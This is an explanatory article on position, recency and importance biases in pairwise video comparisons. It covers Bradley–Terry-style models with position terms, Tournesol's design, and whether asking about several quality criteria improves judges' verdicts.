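# Biases in human pairwise video comparisons: screen position, recency, importance, and the effect of asking about several criteria

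## How pairwise video comparison works and where bias enters

Pairwise comparison measures quality or preference by asking a person, called the judge, which of two items is better and sometimes by how much. A statistical model then turns many such answers into a score for each item. Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s to study attitudes, values and the perceived intensity of physical stimuli, and chess ratings use a closely related method. When the items are videos, the judge watches both, usually side by side on a screen, and picks one.

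The answers have two main uses. Some projects use them to rank existing videos and decide which ones a recommendation system should promote. AI developers use them to test and train models that generate video. In training, a developer often fits a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer, and then trains another model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Both uses assume that the judges' answers reflect the videos, but the answers may also depend on which video was on the left, which one the judge saw last and which aspect of quality stood out. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would randomise the arrangement and correct any remaining bias statistically. Others would ask about several aspects of quality separately, though critics say the extra questions introduce new errors.

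### Why people compare and do not rate

An alternative to pairwise comparison is to rate each video alone. Users of the film site IMDb grade titles from 1 to 10, and social media collect likes. Ratings take little effort, often a single click, but Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity* that the best content may all have the maximum score already, so the scores cannot be used to rank items within the top one per cent.

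People also use the same scale differently. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a mathematics video that might get a lower reliability score than a video on another subject because its reviewers are far more rigorous. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because a strict judge is strict with both videos.

Comparing two items takes more effort than rating one, because a judge has to keep both in mind at once, which is hard with texts and harder with videos. Fageot and colleagues suggest that this effort may lead to more thoughtful answers. They write that rating a climate denialist's content as harmful takes almost no thought, whereas deciding which of two climate explainers should be recommended more widely is difficult and more instructive. Most of the studies they cite favour comparisons, on empirical or theoretical grounds, and they know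 of only one, by Wang and Shah, that argues the opposite.

They propose collecting both ratings and comparisons. They simulated 100 items with known true scores, set the cost of a comparison at eight times that of a rating, and gave the most weight to errors about the best items. With the largest budget, the weighted correlation between recovered and true scores was about 0.6 for either method alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. The simulation did not include screen position, so the result covers cost and precision but not position bias.

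*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), which tests nine video-generating models, had annotators compare clips in pairs and also rate each clip independently, to limit bias in the comparisons. Where the ratings clearly favoured one clip and the comparison favoured the other, the final decision followed the ratings. This rule treats ratings as more reliable than comparisons, contrary to the usual argument. It makes some sense, because a clip rated on its own has no left or right neighbour. But annotators who rate many clips still see them in some order, so order effects can still influence the ratings.

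### The Bradley–Terry model

A set of comparisons is at first only a list of wins and losses, and a video that has beaten weak opponents may have a better record than one that has lost narrowly to strong ones. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each video a score s and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

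P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a precursor in 1927 that used the normal curve instead of this logistic one. With suitable scaling, the two give almost the same probabilities.

When two videos have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring video about 73% of the votes, and a lead of two points about 88%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.7. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these percentages, so only the differences between scores matter.

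An analyst fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Most versions also pull every score slightly towards zero, because otherwise a video that had won its only comparison would get an infinite score. The comparisons must also link all the videos together. If judges compare cooking videos only with each other and physics lectures only with each other, the analyst can't use the votes to place the two groups on one scale.

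The original model handles wins and losses, but many interfaces collect graded answers. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, set out an extension for these. Let r be an answer between −1 and 1, positive when it favours A. The probability of that answer is then proportional to

f(r) · exp(r · (sA − sB))

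where f, the "root law", describes how answers spread out when the two videos have equal scores. If the only permitted answers are −1 and 1, this reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model apart from a change of scale. The gain comes in the middle of the range. As Hoang and colleagues noted in 2021, putting a graded answer of zero into the ordinary formula has the same effect as not answering at all, even though the judge has said something definite: the two videos are about equally good. In the extended model such an answer draws the two scores together.

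### Random error and bias

Judges are inconsistent. The same person may choose differently on another day or press the wrong button, and two careful people may disagree about a close pair. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this by predicting the probability that one video beats the other. Random error shrinks as votes accumulate. If two videos are equally good, one video's share of the votes has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 independent votes and 0.5 percentage points after 10,000.

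Bias pushes the answers in the same direction each time, and more votes do not wash it out. A preference for one side of the screen is easy to write into the model, as a position term b added to the score difference:

P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_left − s_right + b)))

If two videos are of equal quality and b = 0.2, the left one wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55%. If the same video is on the left every time, a model without b will estimate that it leads by 0.2 points, when the true difference is zero. More votes make this false lead look more reliable. A 55% share is one standard error above half after 100 votes, which an analyst would reasonably attribute to chance, but ten standard errors above half after 10,000 votes.

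The same position effect b changes win rates most when the two videos are close in quality. Between equal videos, being on the favoured side raises a video's win rate by five percentage points. When a video leads by three points, the same advantage raises its win rate from 95.3% to 96.1%, less than one percentage point. The larger effect on close contests matters because the main reason for preferring comparisons to ratings is to tell good videos apart from very good ones.

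A single b also averages over judges, so if half lean left and half lean right by the same amount, b comes out near zero even though screen position affected every judge. Analysts can estimate b together with the scores if someone recorded which side each video was on.

### Tournesol as an example

Tournesol is an open-source platform where volunteers judge what recommendation algorithms should promote. A Swiss association of the same name develops it, and several of the researchers behind it work or have worked at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, the volunteers' judgments go into a public dataset used to train algorithms that recommend videos in English, French and German.

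A contributor chooses two YouTube videos and moves a slider between them. In the version that Hoang and colleagues described in 2021, the slider ran from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better), and 50 meant that the two deserved similar scores. By default, contributors saw one general question, whether a video "should be largely recommended", and their answer to it is the overall verdict.

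Contributors could also compare the two videos on nine optional criteria, each a single aspect of quality:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
- clear and pedagogical
- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks
- entertaining and relaxing

The designers kept these criteria optional because they feared that too many complex questions would overwhelm newcomers. Contributors could skip any criterion, or answer it and rate their confidence from 0 to 3. The project's wiki defined each criterion in detail, but Hoang and colleagues warned data users that most people would probably go by the name alone. Two contributors who compare videos on "important and actionable" may therefore interpret it somewhat differently.

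The slider has since changed. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-step scale from −10 to 10 and a question about which of the two videos the contributor would recommend more widely. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering over 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user and 11 appearances per video. In 2021, a few contributors supplied most of the data and the majority supplied very little. If that pattern has held, the typical user has made fewer than 19 comparisons.

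With 11 votes, the standard error on a video's share of wins is about 15 percentage points, so a five-point lean to the left would be too small to detect in any one video's results. Across 190,000 votes it would be easy to detect, but its cause would still be uncertain, because contributors choose the two videos themselves and their placement is not purely random. If someone tends to enter their favourite first and the first video appears on the left, the left video will win more often even if position has no effect on their judgement.

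The Solidago software turns these answers into public scores. It first fits the graded Bradley–Terry model to each contributor's answers separately. It then puts the contributors' scores on a common scale and combines them, giving more weight to more trusted accounts and limiting how far any single account can move a result. These safeguards are meant to protect against fake or malicious accounts. They would not remove a slight bias shared by most honest contributors, because it would not make any one account look unusual.

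The scoring model does not correct for position bias either. Hoang and colleagues treat comparisons as antisymmetric, so an answer of 3 in favour of A counts the same whether A or B comes first. Fageot and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2025 theory. This keeps the mathematics simple and is right for judges without a position bias, but any bias that judges do have goes into the videos' scores. Under the root law that Solidago uses, a bias of b = 0.2 would move the average answer on two equal videos by about two-thirds of a step on the 21-step slider, too little for contributors to notice in their own answers.

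### The three effects

The left-position effect is a shift in choices towards the video on the left, regardless of its content. It is b in the formula above, and a negative value means a preference for the video on the right.

The recency effect is a shift towards the video the judge saw last. A video can also be recent because its maker published it last, or because the judge added it to the comparison interface last. Suppose a contributor watches a new release on Monday and a ten-year-old lecture on Thursday, then opens Tournesol and enters the lecture first. The lecture was watched more recently, but the new release was published and entered more recently. Preferring new releases may be reasonable, for instance where older videos are out of date. From here on, "recency" refers only to what the judge saw last.

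*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), a study of students grading one another's projects, defines the effect in the same way. It tested whether, among projects a student had graded equally, the student's later pairwise answers favoured those seen earlier or more recently, and compared the results with 100 random reshufflings of the order. The grades serve as a rough control for quality, which a list of video votes alone lacks.

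The importance effect shifts the overall verdict towards the video that is stronger on the criterion the judge finds most important or most salient. Suppose A leads B by one point on reliability, B leads A by one point on clarity, and the judge, on reflection, would weight the two criteria equally. The overall difference is then zero. But if reliability is more salient to the judge and gets a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for clarity, A leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and wins about 55% of the time, the same as with a position term of 0.2.

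Swapping the videos reverses the position effect, but the importance effect follows A to the other side of the screen and looks like a genuine advantage, so it needs a different test. Judges are entitled to care more about reliability than about clarity, and their overall verdict should reflect that. The weighting becomes a bias when it comes from whatever caught the judge's attention and differs from what the judge would prefer to prefer (Tournesol's researchers call this a volition). A single overall answer does not show whether the weighting was legitimate or biased.

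### Why video makes the effects hard to separate

A judge can take in two photographs almost at once and look back and forth between them. Videos with sound have to run one after the other, so every comparison has an order as well as an arrangement. If the judge starts with the left video, the right one is also the one seen last. Write c for the recency effect. The chance that the left video wins now depends on

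s_left − s_right + b − c

and the votes reveal only the difference b − c. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.2, two equal videos split the votes evenly, and an analyst would find no sign of either effect. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3 the left video gets 55%, the same as with b = 0.2 and no recency effect at all.

Having some judges start on the right makes it possible to separate the side effect b from the recency effect c. These judges see the left video last, so the expression becomes s_left − s_right + b + c. With equal videos, the average of the two results on the log-odds scale gives b, and half the difference between them gives c. This requires a record of which video each judge watched first, or an interface that fixes the order. If every judge starts on the left, randomising the sides stops either effect from favouring a particular video on average, but it does not separate b from c.

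Screen position is an unreliable sign of which video someone watched first. People used to reading from left to right may well play the left video first, but this is a guess and depends on the interface. It is a poor guess on Tournesol, where the browser extension lets contributors compare videos they have just watched, save videos to a "rate later" list or import their YouTube history. They may have watched the videos days before comparing them, and in either order. In 2021 the platform recorded response times and slider movements, neither of which shows which video a contributor watched first.

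Comparing long videos also depends on memory. By the time a judge finishes a second twenty-minute lecture, the details of the first have begun to fade, so the judge is partly comparing a fresh impression with a remembered one. Hoang and colleagues considered suggesting pairs that a contributor had recently watched and assessed, to reduce the mental effort. That would help with forgetting, but one video would still be fresher in memory than the other.

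Tests of AI video generators mostly avoid the problem of forgetting by using very short clips. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs of clips from six models, without knowing which model had made which clip. The software randomized the left and right positions for every pair and locked the voting buttons for ten seconds, long enough for each clip to play through at least once. The annotators then had to choose one clip and say whether it was slightly, clearly or much better. But when clips loop, neither is clearly the last one viewed, and the one a judge saw last may just be the one they glanced at before voting. A recency effect measured this way may differ in size from one measured on two lectures watched three days apart.

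## The case for randomising positions and correcting statistically

Screen position is the easiest of the three effects to deal with because the researcher controls it. A researcher can put a clip on the left for one judge and on the right for the next, whereas how much a judge cares about clarity is outside the researcher's control. A side preference also does not depend on the videos' content, so a balanced design cancels most of it even when its cause and strength are unknown. A position term in the statistical model can correct for the rest. Judges still answer only one question, with no extra ones to misread or tire of. Researchers can handle viewing order the same way, as long as the software decides which clip plays first.

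### Random placement and counterbalancing

With random placement, each video has an equal chance of appearing on the left in each comparison. Counterbalancing fixes the split in advance, so that each pair appears equally often in both arrangements.

Suppose video A's true score is one point higher than B's, and the judges have a left-position effect of b = 0.5. When A is on the left, its lead grows to 1.5 and it wins 81.8% of the votes. When A is on the right, its lead shrinks to 0.5 and it wins 62.2%. If A appears on each side equally often, it wins 72.0% overall, compared with 73.1% if the judges had no side preference.

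The better video still wins more than half the votes, so the ranking does not change. However, fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to a 72.0% win rate slightly underestimates the lead, giving a gap of ln(0.720/0.280), or about 0.94 instead of 1. The position effects do not cancel exactly because the curve that links scores to win rates flattens towards the top. Being on the left adds 8.7 percentage points to A's win rate, while being on the right takes away 10.9.

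Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the general rule in *OSCAR*, a study of AI models that judge other models' answers. Let D be the share of choices that go to the first of two equally good items, minus the share that go to the second. With balanced arrangements, the gaps between closely matched items shrink by a factor of about 1 − D². In the example above, D is 0.245, so the factor is 0.94. For a judge who picks the first of two equal items 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% of the gap remains. The researchers estimated the side preferences of 15 AI judges on one set of questions and measured the shrinkage on another. The predicted and measured values correlated at 0.99 on a log scale. The derivation assumes only that choices follow a logistic curve, so it also holds for people if their choices do.

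Shrinkage does little harm when every judge has the same side preference, but it can change a ranking when judges with different side preferences compare different videos. Suppose A truly leads C by 1.0 points and B leads C by 0.9. If the judges who compare A with C have a side preference of b = 1, and those who compare B with C have none, the fitted leads are 0.80 and 0.90, so B ranks above A even with perfect counterbalancing.

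Positions also have to be balanced within each pair. Suppose A, B and C are equally good videos and b = 0.5. A is always on the left against B and always on the right against C, and B and C are never compared directly. A appears equally often on each side, but the fitted model puts A half a point above B and C half a point above A, so C ends up a full point above B. Even a modest imbalance can distort the estimates. In a calculation by Liu and colleagues with b = 1, the better item came first in 40% of comparisons, and the fitted effect of quality fell to 0.53 of its true value. With an even split, it would have been about 0.8.

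Randomly assigning videos to sides seldom produces an exact balance. In ten comparisons of a pair, an even split comes up about a quarter of the time, and a split of eight to two or worse about 11% of the time. This imbalance is part of ordinary sampling error, and its effect shrinks as votes accumulate. But *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) points out that a random order is fair only on average, so a competition held only once may still be biased by the order it drew. A video with three votes has much the same problem, so it is worth counterbalancing the sides, or at least recording them.

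In a large randomised dataset, each side should win about half the time if judges have no side preference. In *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2021), 4,091 crowd workers judged which of two faces was older in 250,249 shuffled pairs, and chose the left-hand face in 50.07% of their answers. Individual judges could still have had opposite side preferences that cancelled out.

### Putting position into the model

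The shrinkage disappears if the analyst averages log-odds instead of percentages. A win rate of 81.8% corresponds to log-odds of 1.5, and 62.2% to 0.5. The mean of these log-odds is the true gap, 1, and half their difference is the position effect, 0.5.

In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver built an order effect into the Bradley–Terry model. They multiplied the strength of the first-presented item by a constant. If each video has strength π = exp(s), and the left-hand video counts as the first,

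P(left beats right) = g · π_left / (g · π_left + π_right)

Setting g = exp(b) turns this into the position term b introduced earlier, so b = 0.5 means that being on the left multiplies a video's strength by about 1.65. Sports statisticians use the same formula for home advantage. The maximum likelihood estimate of g makes the predicted number of wins for the left equal the observed number. The software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) fits such a term as a standard option, so the correction takes little work once the sides are recorded. Liu and colleagues warn against relabelling the preferred item as "A" in the records, because that erases the information needed to estimate the term.

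Davidson and Beaver also considered adding the order effect to the probability instead of multiplying the strength. Multiplying is attractive because the size of the effect then does not depend on how strong the items are, according to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021). *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) relaxes that assumption. The assumption might fail if, for example, judges lean left more when both videos are poor and they hardly care which wins. When ties are allowed, the position constant in the classical version leaves the weight of a tie unchanged, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), so the chance of a tie depends partly on which item comes first. In the 2026 model, position affects only which item wins.

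Randomising positions and modelling position bias work well together. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users submit a data-analysis task and vote between two AI-written reports in randomly assigned positions. The leaderboard, based on 2,038 votes, relies on randomisation alone to deal with position bias. When the researchers then studied which features of a report attract votes, they added a term for any remaining preference for the first position.

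### factorBT

Davidson and Beaver's model gives everyone the same side preference. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, proposed a model called factorBT that lets judges differ and can handle several irrelevant features at once. The researchers worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, which collects large numbers of comparisons from paid crowd workers. Writing σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), they set the chance that judge k prefers item i to item j at

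σ(γ_k) · σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − σ(γ_k)) · σ(x · r_k)

In this formula, the judge follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with probability σ(γ_k). Otherwise, the answer depends only on features that should not matter. The list x has one entry for each such feature, which is 1 if only item i has it, −1 if only item j has it, and 0 if both or neither do. For screen position, the entry is 1 when i is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Other entries might stand for a page's background design or a colourful but useless picture. The list r_k holds the judge's reaction to each feature, and x · r_k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

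The table compares two hypothetical judges. The first attends to content 80% of the time and otherwise chooses the left video 88% of the time (a reaction of 2 to the left position). The second follows the Davidson–Beaver model with b = 0.5. Each cell gives the better video's chance of winning when it is on the left, then when it is on the right.

| True lead | Davidson–Beaver | factorBT |
|---|---|---|
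| 0 points | 62.2% / 37.8% | 57.6% / 42.4% |
| 1 point | 81.8% / 62.2% | 76.1% / 60.9% |
| 3 points | 97.1% / 92.4% | 93.8% / 78.6% |

In factorBT, swapping the sides changes the win rate by 15 points however unequal the two videos are. In the Davidson–Beaver model, the change shrinks from 24 points to 5 as the videos become more unequal. FactorBT fits a judge who sometimes clicks without looking, while the Davidson–Beaver model fits an attentive judge who favours the left video when the choice is close. Researchers can find out which model fits their judges better by including some pairs with an obvious winner and swapping the sides.

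Fitting factorBT means finding the scores and judge parameters that make the observed answers most probable. An imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item keeps the scores finite. The fit gives less weight to answers that habit could explain. For two equal items and the judge in the table, a vote for the right-hand item affects the scores about 36% more than a vote for the left-hand one. CrowdBT, an earlier model, estimates only how reliable each judge is, so it would treat someone who always picks the left as a random guesser and give that person's votes no weight. A drawback of factorBT's extra flexibility is that the result depends on the starting values, as Bugakova and colleagues note. The Davidson–Beaver model avoids this because its likelihood has a single peak.

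They first tested factorBT in a simulation with 100 items, 400 pairs and ten judges per pair, drawn from a pool of 100. The recovered scores correlated with the true ones at 0.92 and the judges' γ values at 0.81, but the reactions to the two irrelevant features correlated at only 0.50 and 0.47. With about 40 answers per judge, the model estimated item scores much better than individual judges' biases. The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, defined as the share of pairs in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, so this is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.92, which would normally put around 87% of pairs in order. They then compared factorBT with four other methods: ordinary Bradley–Terry, CrowdBT, pairwise HITS (which weights judges by how often they agree with the current ranking), and a linear model from 2016 with a position term for each judge.

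The first real dataset contained 13,856 comparisons by 624 workers, who had to say which of two text passages was harder to read. Experts had graded the difficulty of some of the 490 passages, so the results could be checked against their grades. The researchers then added simulated workers who always chose passage A, up to the number of real workers. Only factorBT's accuracy held steady, and it was also the highest with no simulated workers. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the gain on the original data is hard to state exactly. The stability is not very surprising, because the second half of the formula describes exactly this kind of worker. Attentive judges who lean slightly towards one position would be a harder test.

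Two further datasets used search results and had 194 workers each. In one, workers compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth for 133 queries. Google should clearly win, but some workers could recognise Yandex from its design and tended to favour it, perhaps because they were working on Yandex's crowdsourcing platform. As the researchers added workers who always chose the left side, only factorBT and ordinary Bradley–Terry kept Google ahead throughout, and factorBT was the more stable of the two.

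The other dataset compared Yandex's first page of results with Google's results for a spoiled query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". Half the simulated workers always chose the page on the left, and half always chose Yandex. Only factorBT and CrowdBT gave the right answer throughout, and CrowdBT looked steadier. Bugakova and colleagues wrote that this case needs more study. It is also an odd test of resistance to bias, because Yandex had the better page and the workers who always chose it were always right.

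### Later evidence

The open-source toolkit Crowd-Kit includes noisyBT, a relative of factorBT. Its documentation, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry*, lists two parameters for each worker, a skill and a probability of choosing the left item. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, compared noisyBT with ordinary Bradley–Terry on real data without simulated workers. On the reading-difficulty comparisons, noisyBT's rank correlation with the truth was 0.238, against 0.246 for the ordinary model. On the face photographs it was 0.744 against 0.737. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so they give little reason to prefer either model. The faces were an easy case because left and right answers were almost exactly balanced, but factorBT had done better on the same reading data. Ordinary paid workers may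 have too little side preference, or give too few answers each, for correcting each judge separately to help.

Some later models leave out bias. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater either follows the Bradley–Terry model or chooses at random, which is equivalent to factorBT with every reaction set to zero. This model can give less weight to a careless rater, but it cannot recover any information from a rater who consistently favours the video on the left.

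Liu and colleagues' statistical model, OSCAR, gives each judge a sensitivity to quality and terms for position, answer length and whether an answer comes from the judge's own family of models. Across 65,208 verdicts by AI judges in four datasets, adding the position term alone cut prediction error on held-out data by 14 to 23%. On one dataset, MT-Bench, it also changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, in agreement with a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. This is the best evidence that the correction can matter in practice, but it comes from judges with unusually strong position preferences. One of them chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments when it saw the same pairs in both orders. The correction would improve results less for people with weaker side preferences.

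### When users choose and place the videos

All these corrections work only if a video's side is unrelated to how much the judge likes it, and Tournesol cannot guarantee that while contributors place the videos themselves. Suppose a contributor always puts the favourite on the left, and rates A one point above B and B one point above C. Without a position term, the model scores the three videos one point apart, as the contributor intended. With a position term of b = 1, giving all three videos the same score fits both answers equally well. Because the fit also pulls scores towards zero, the model will give them equal scores and lose a real preference.

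Tournesol's model has no such term, and the formula that Hoang and colleagues use shows why the side makes no difference to it. Let r be the answer, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and positive when it favours the left, and let t = s_left − s_right. The quantity the software minimises for each answer, apart from the pull towards zero, is

ln(sinh(t) / t) − r · t

Swapping the two videos reverses the signs of t and r, which leaves both parts of the expression unchanged. The loss function that Hoang and colleagues published in 2021 also depended only on the answer and the score difference.

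Adding a side preference means replacing t with s_left − s_right + b. This is a small change to the formula, but the fitting procedure would also have to change, and the platform would need to randomise the sides and store each video's side with the answer. The interface could shuffle the two videos after the contributor has picked them, so contributors could still choose any pair. The change would not help with the comparisons already made.

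Tournesol fits each contributor's scores separately, and its current model guarantees that making a contributor's answers more favourable to a video never lowers that video's score. Estimating a separate position bias b for each contributor would break this guarantee, even with random sides. Suppose a contributor puts A one point ahead of C and B one point ahead of C, with C on the right both times, and then rates A and B equal with A on the left. The fit is b = 0, with A and B each one point above C. If the contributor now moves the last answer half a point towards A, the three answers fit exactly with b = 0.5 and A and B each only half a point above C, so an answer more favourable to A has lowered its score. Estimating a single b from everyone's comparisons would nearly eliminate this problem, since one person's answer would hardly change b, but contributors with unusual habits would then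 get the wrong correction.

### Why a position term leaves the importance effect in place

If the earlier judge, whose extra weight on reliability gives A an unwarranted lead of 0.2 in log-odds over the clearer B, also favours the video on the left by 0.5, A wins 66.8% of votes on the left and 42.6% on the right. These shares are log-odds of 0.7 and −0.3. The analyst correctly estimates the position effect as half the difference, 0.5, but mistakes the mean, 0.2, for A's advantage in quality.

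*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that more votes do not help to measure judges' bias towards a fixed feature of an item. Let s be an item's score, x the amount of the feature it has, and c the judges' bias towards that feature, so that votes depend on s + c · x. Adding 0.2 · x to every score and subtracting 0.2 from c leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so the data cannot favour one version over the other. A position effect can be measured because the same two videos can be shown in both arrangements, whereas swapping them does not change which is more reliable. In a check on 48 sets of verdicts by AI judges, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. If judges differ, their votes can show that one gives reliability more weight than another, but not which weight is right.

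An analyst can still get an estimate by assuming that the feature is unrelated to true quality. Xu and colleagues found that this assumption helps when it is roughly right, but does harm once the correlation between the feature and quality exceeds a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. The assumption is poor for an importance effect, because reliability is part of what makes a video good. Entering reliability in factorBT as an irrelevant feature would make the same mistake.

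The votes that Sun and colleagues collected show this difficulty in human judgements. The researchers could estimate the effect of individual features because they scored models, and each model's reports varied. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, with position, the competing models and eight other features held constant. In 37 comparisons where three AI judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct, users chose the more correct one only 40.5% of the time. The figures may have distracted users, or users may have wanted figures in a report, which is a reasonable preference.

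Xu and colleagues found a way to separate a feature from the rest of an item's quality, which is to present the same content in two versions that differ only in that feature. For videos, a researcher could show the same lecture with clear narration and with muddled narration. The researcher could then measure from the votes how much clarity affects the overall verdict, but would still have to ask the judges how much they think it should.

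## The case for asking about several criteria

Supporters of asking about several criteria argue that a judge's first overall answer often differs from the one they would give after some thought. Counterbalancing screen positions does not fix this, because it does not make individual judgments less hasty, however many are collected. Separate questions about reliability, clarity and other aspects are meant to make judges slow down and consider what they may have overlooked before they settle on a final answer.

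### Instinctive preferences and volitions

People often make up their minds faster than they realise. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) argues that people react emotionally to something new almost at once, but expect to weigh the evidence patiently before reaching a conclusion. A judge may therefore decide within the first minute and still believe they considered both videos fairly.

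Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Inversion Problem* that recommender systems predict clicks, which people can make mindlessly, while their designers hope to learn preferences. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Pink argue that algorithms should help people get closer to what they would choose using their most considered judgment and all the information available at the time.

Hoang and colleagues call such considered judgments volitions, or second-order preferences, meaning what a person would prefer to prefer. Suppose a contributor enjoyed a video mocking flat-earthers and watched an explanation of how vaccine trials work out of duty. The contributor instinctively prefers the first video. But Tournesol asks which video deserves to be recommended widely, and on reflection the contributor might wish they preferred the second. The researchers expected many contributors to answer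 without considering all the side effects of promoting a video to a large audience.

They also expected that combining many criteria would give a more reliable judgment of what to recommend. In the platform's early data, most criteria correlated only weakly with one another, which suggests that the extra questions collect different information. However, "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks" overlapped somewhat, as did "important and actionable" and "encourages better habits".

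Nobody had settled how to combine the answers. A simple weighted sum treats every step on the reliability scale alike, but Hoang and colleagues point out that the step from misleading to reasonably reliable seems to matter far more than the step from reasonably to extremely reliable. They hoped to make progress by comparing combinations of the optional criteria with the overall verdict. This is somewhat circular, because a formula tuned to reproduce quick overall verdicts will also reproduce the weights behind them, including any excessive weight on whatever stood out most.

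### How extra questions might change the answer

In the first step of the proposed mechanism, naming a criterion draws a judge's attention to something they had overlooked. Suppose a judge watches a lively lecture on nuclear power and then a dry one, and is inclined to prefer the lively one. When asked which lecture is more reliable, which they hadn't considered, the judge remembers that the lively lecturer gave no sources.

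Second, the judge spends more time on the pair. Nine further questions at ten seconds each would add a minute and a half, long enough for the judge to reconsider. Third, a specific question requires specific evidence. To say which lecture is clearer, the judge has to recall or replay something from each, and neither a lecture's side of the screen nor how recently the judge watched it is a reason to call it clearer. Finally, the judge forms the overall verdict with the separate answers in view.

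The left-position effect depends mainly on the third step. If judges favor the left video because they see little difference between the two, finding a real difference should reduce that preference. Extra time helps only if they use it to look at the videos. A contributor who clicks without looking may click left ten times instead of once, and averaging the ten answers won't remove the bias, because if each answer includes a position term of 0.2, the average does too.

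Specific questions alone don't correct the recency effect, because the judge may not remember the first video in enough detail to answer them. Someone who watched one lecture on Monday and the other on Thursday may remember roughly how good the first was, but not how well the lecturer explained a particular graph. Judging its clarity then requires a more detailed memory than judging it overall. Unless the judge replays part of the first video, detailed criteria could even increase the advantage of the one seen last.

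To reduce the importance effect, the judge has to attend to the neglected aspects and use them in the verdict. More time alone may not be enough, because the judge could use it to think harder about the aspect that already stood out. Separate answers also let an analyst correct for this bias, even if the judge hasn't reflected at all. In the earlier example, too much weight on reliability gave A a lead of 0.2 points. With separate answers on reliability and clarity, the analyst can weight the two equally, which reduces the lead to zero.

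Someone must still choose the criteria's weights. Tournesol partly leaves this to viewers, who can set the importance of each criterion with sliders and get a ranking by weighted sum. The method also requires judges to judge each criterion separately, which a halo effect would prevent.

### Whether the parts should come first

The last step in the mechanism requires asking about the criteria before the overall question. A judge who has already picked a winner has a reason to defend that choice, and may answer the criteria to match it. The extra answers would then justify a hasty verdict without improving it. Letting the judge revise the verdict at the end would help a little, but the first answer would still influence the revision.

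Tournesol contributors who switch on the optional criteria have probably read the default overall question first, and may have answered it first too.

*TasteRoute* (2026), which matches video generators to individual users' tastes, deliberately asks annotators to choose between videos before asking what influenced the choice. New annotators first fill in a questionnaire that asks, among other things, which qualities matter most to them. They then compare four pairs of reference videos. After each choice, they name up to two factors that influenced it and say whether their preference was slight, moderate or strong. The designers added the comparisons because people's reported preferences may not match their choices.

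This is nearly the opposite of Tournesol's view, since it treats the choice as the better evidence and the stated priorities as suspect. The two projects have different goals, though. An instinctive choice may be what a designer needs to predict which clip a particular person will enjoy, but it is weaker evidence of what that person thinks millions of others should watch.

Decision researchers distinguish holistic judgment, in which a person gives one overall rating, from disaggregated judgment, in which the person rates each aspect separately. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes an early trial of disaggregated judgment in the Israeli army. In 1955, he had the job of redesigning the interview that the army used to judge recruits' fitness for combat. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and then forming a general impression, which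 was almost useless for predicting how well the recruit would do.

Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions for each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held. Interviewers had to cover the traits in a fixed order and score each from 1 to 5 before moving on. He wanted to stop a favourable first impression from influencing the other scores. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the six scores, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score.

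After several hundred interviews, he compared the scores with commanding officers' later evaluations. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old general impressions, though still far from perfectly. To his surprise, the eyes-closed score did just as well as the sum.

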